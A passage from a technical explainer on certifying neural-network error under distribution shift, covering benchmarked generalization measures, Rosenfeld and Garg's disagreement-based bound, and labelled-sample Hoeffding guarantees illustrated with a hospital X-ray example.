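| Distance from initialisation | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Parameter norm ÷ margin | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.18 |

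Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the parameters move a short distance in a bad direction. The input gradient norm is how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image. Even the best of these scores is modest, since a score of 0.29 means the measure ranks about 65% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties.

Most of the norm-based measures scored close to zero or below it, with or without the shift. The inverse margin scored higher, but it contains no norm. The benchmark didn't test the full bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which divides the product of spectral norms by the margin. The PAC-Bayes bound ranked networks slightly worse than chance, but its prior was not fitted to data, so this result is not evidence against the fitted priors of Breitholtz and Johansson.

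The results also depend on the architecture and on which training setting varies. Measures of calibration, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, averaged 0.36 on corrupted images for one architecture but 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two. For the first architecture, many measures ranked networks well when the weight decay varied, but at about chance level or worse when the learning rate varied.

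Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups, and recorded how far its gap was from the smallest in the group. On a scale from 0 for the best network to 1 for the worst, sharpness times distance from initialisation averaged 0.13, the input gradient norm 0.14 and a random choice 0.39. Accuracy on clean validation images scored 0.18, with a confidence interval that overlaps those of the two leading measures. Nakai and colleagues excluded networks that had not fitted their training data closely from this part of the analysis, using a threshold they had not set in advance.

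A small gap also does not guarantee a low error, because a network that does badly on its training data can still have a small gap. When Nakai and colleagues looked instead at the drop from clean to altered test images, the scores were generally lower. The input gradient norm then scored best, with 0.15 for corruptions and 0.22 for perturbations.

### Disagreement in place of labels

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a bound for one trained network that requires unlabelled inputs from P and no density ratio. For two classifiers f and f′, define

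Δ(f, f′) = P(f ≠ f′) − Q(f ≠ f′).

If t is the true labelling rule, then R_P(f) = R_Q(f) + Δ(f, t) by definition. Nobody knows t, so the method trains a critic, a second classifier f′ that agrees with f on inputs from Q but disagrees with it as often as possible on inputs from P. If Δ(f, f′) is at least as large as Δ(f, t), it can take the place of Δ(f, t). With n labelled samples from Q and N unlabelled inputs from P, Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

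R_P(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Δ̂(f, f′) + √( (4/n + 1/N)·ln(1/δ)/2 ),

where Δ̂ is the value of Δ on the samples. The factor 4 arises because a labelled sample can change the sum in either direction. For 10,000 samples of each kind, the last term is 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Strictly, this calculation requires a critic fitted on other data.

The distance D(P, Q) of Ben-David and colleagues is defined over every pair of models in the class, but this bound uses only pairs that include f. It also restricts the critic to linear classifiers that use the trained network's features or outputs. Without such a restriction, whenever a classifier can tell P from Q, a critic could agree with f on every sample from Q and disagree on every input from P, which would make the bound vacuous.

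The restriction to linear critics is also the weak point, because the true rule may be more complicated than any linear critic. In the hospital example with 10% older patients in Q, f errs on half of the older patients and Δ(f, t) is 0.20. Before the sampling term is added, a critic that disagrees with f on all older patients gives a bound of 45%, and one that disagrees on 60% of them gives 29%. If the best critic that training finds disagrees on only 30%, the bound is 17%, which is below the true risk of 25%.

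Rosenfeld and Garg assume that this last case doesn't happen. They acknowledge that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so the theorem doesn't independently support the bound. They argue that simple functions of existing network features can often achieve high accuracy under a shift. If every simple rule that fits the data from Q implies a low error on P, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule.

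The evidence for the bound is therefore mainly empirical. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on image benchmarks, including satellite photographs and object pictures in different styles, and report that it held "effectively 100% of the time". The few violations, which they say they expected, all involved one type of learned representation. The bound remained informative for drops in accuracy as large as 70%. Three earlier methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data were accurate on average, but usually overestimated it, and by more when the true accuracy was lower.

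This is a much better record than the other computable bounds have, and it covers realistic shifts. But it can't rule out a new hospital where no simple critic approximates the true rule. Labelled data from P could reveal such a failure.

### A few labelled samples from P

Suppose a radiologist labels scans that were drawn at random from P and not used in training. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the risk under P directly. At 95% confidence, the risk exceeds the error on these scans by at most 12 percentage points for 100 scans, 5.5 for 500 and 2.7 for 2,000. This guarantee requires no density ratio, overlap or smoothness, and it holds even if the relation between scans and labels has changed.

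The next table compares this guarantee with the others for the model in the hospital example, which has a risk of 25% under P. It assumes that older patients make up 10% of Q, that there are 10,000 labelled samples from Q, and that every measured error equals its true value. The last column gives the number of labelled scans from P that would yield the same guarantee.

| Method | What one must know or assume | Guaranteed error | Equivalent labels from P |
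|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average on held-out samples | exact weights | 29% | 900 |
| Disagreement bound, critic disagrees on 60% of older patients | critic is good enough | 32% | 330 |
| Variance bound | d₂ | 34% | 183 |
| Total variation bound | total variation distance | 45% | 38 |
| Weighted PAC-Bayes bound, divergence of 100 | exact weights | 47% | 31 |

The variance and total variation rows do not include the sampling error in the risk under Q. Only the PAC-Bayes row can cover a network trained on the same samples, which partly explains its poor result. For this model, 1,000 labelled scans from P give a stronger guarantee than any of these methods achieves with 10,000 scans from Q.

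With five errors in 100 scans, Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk to 17%, and an exact binomial calculation limits it to 10%. A small labelled sample can also be used to decide when to stop training, which the PAC-Bayes bounds failed to do. With 600 labelled scans from P, a margin of 7.1 percentage points holds simultaneously for twenty saved versions of a network.

In the X-ray task, setting aside 30% of the data for the prior would leave about 15,700 of the ChestX-ray14 images in Q. Testing a network on these images without training on them gives a margin of 1.0 percentage point.

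Labels from P are not always available. A developer may not know which hospitals will use a network, and for some diseases the correct label emerges only after years. The number of labels needed also grows with the number of sites, since 600 labels at each of 100 hospitals make 60,000. Certifying a very low error rate takes many labels as well. A network must classify about 3,000 labelled scans from P without a mistake to show, at 95% confidence, that it errs on fewer than one scan in a thousand.
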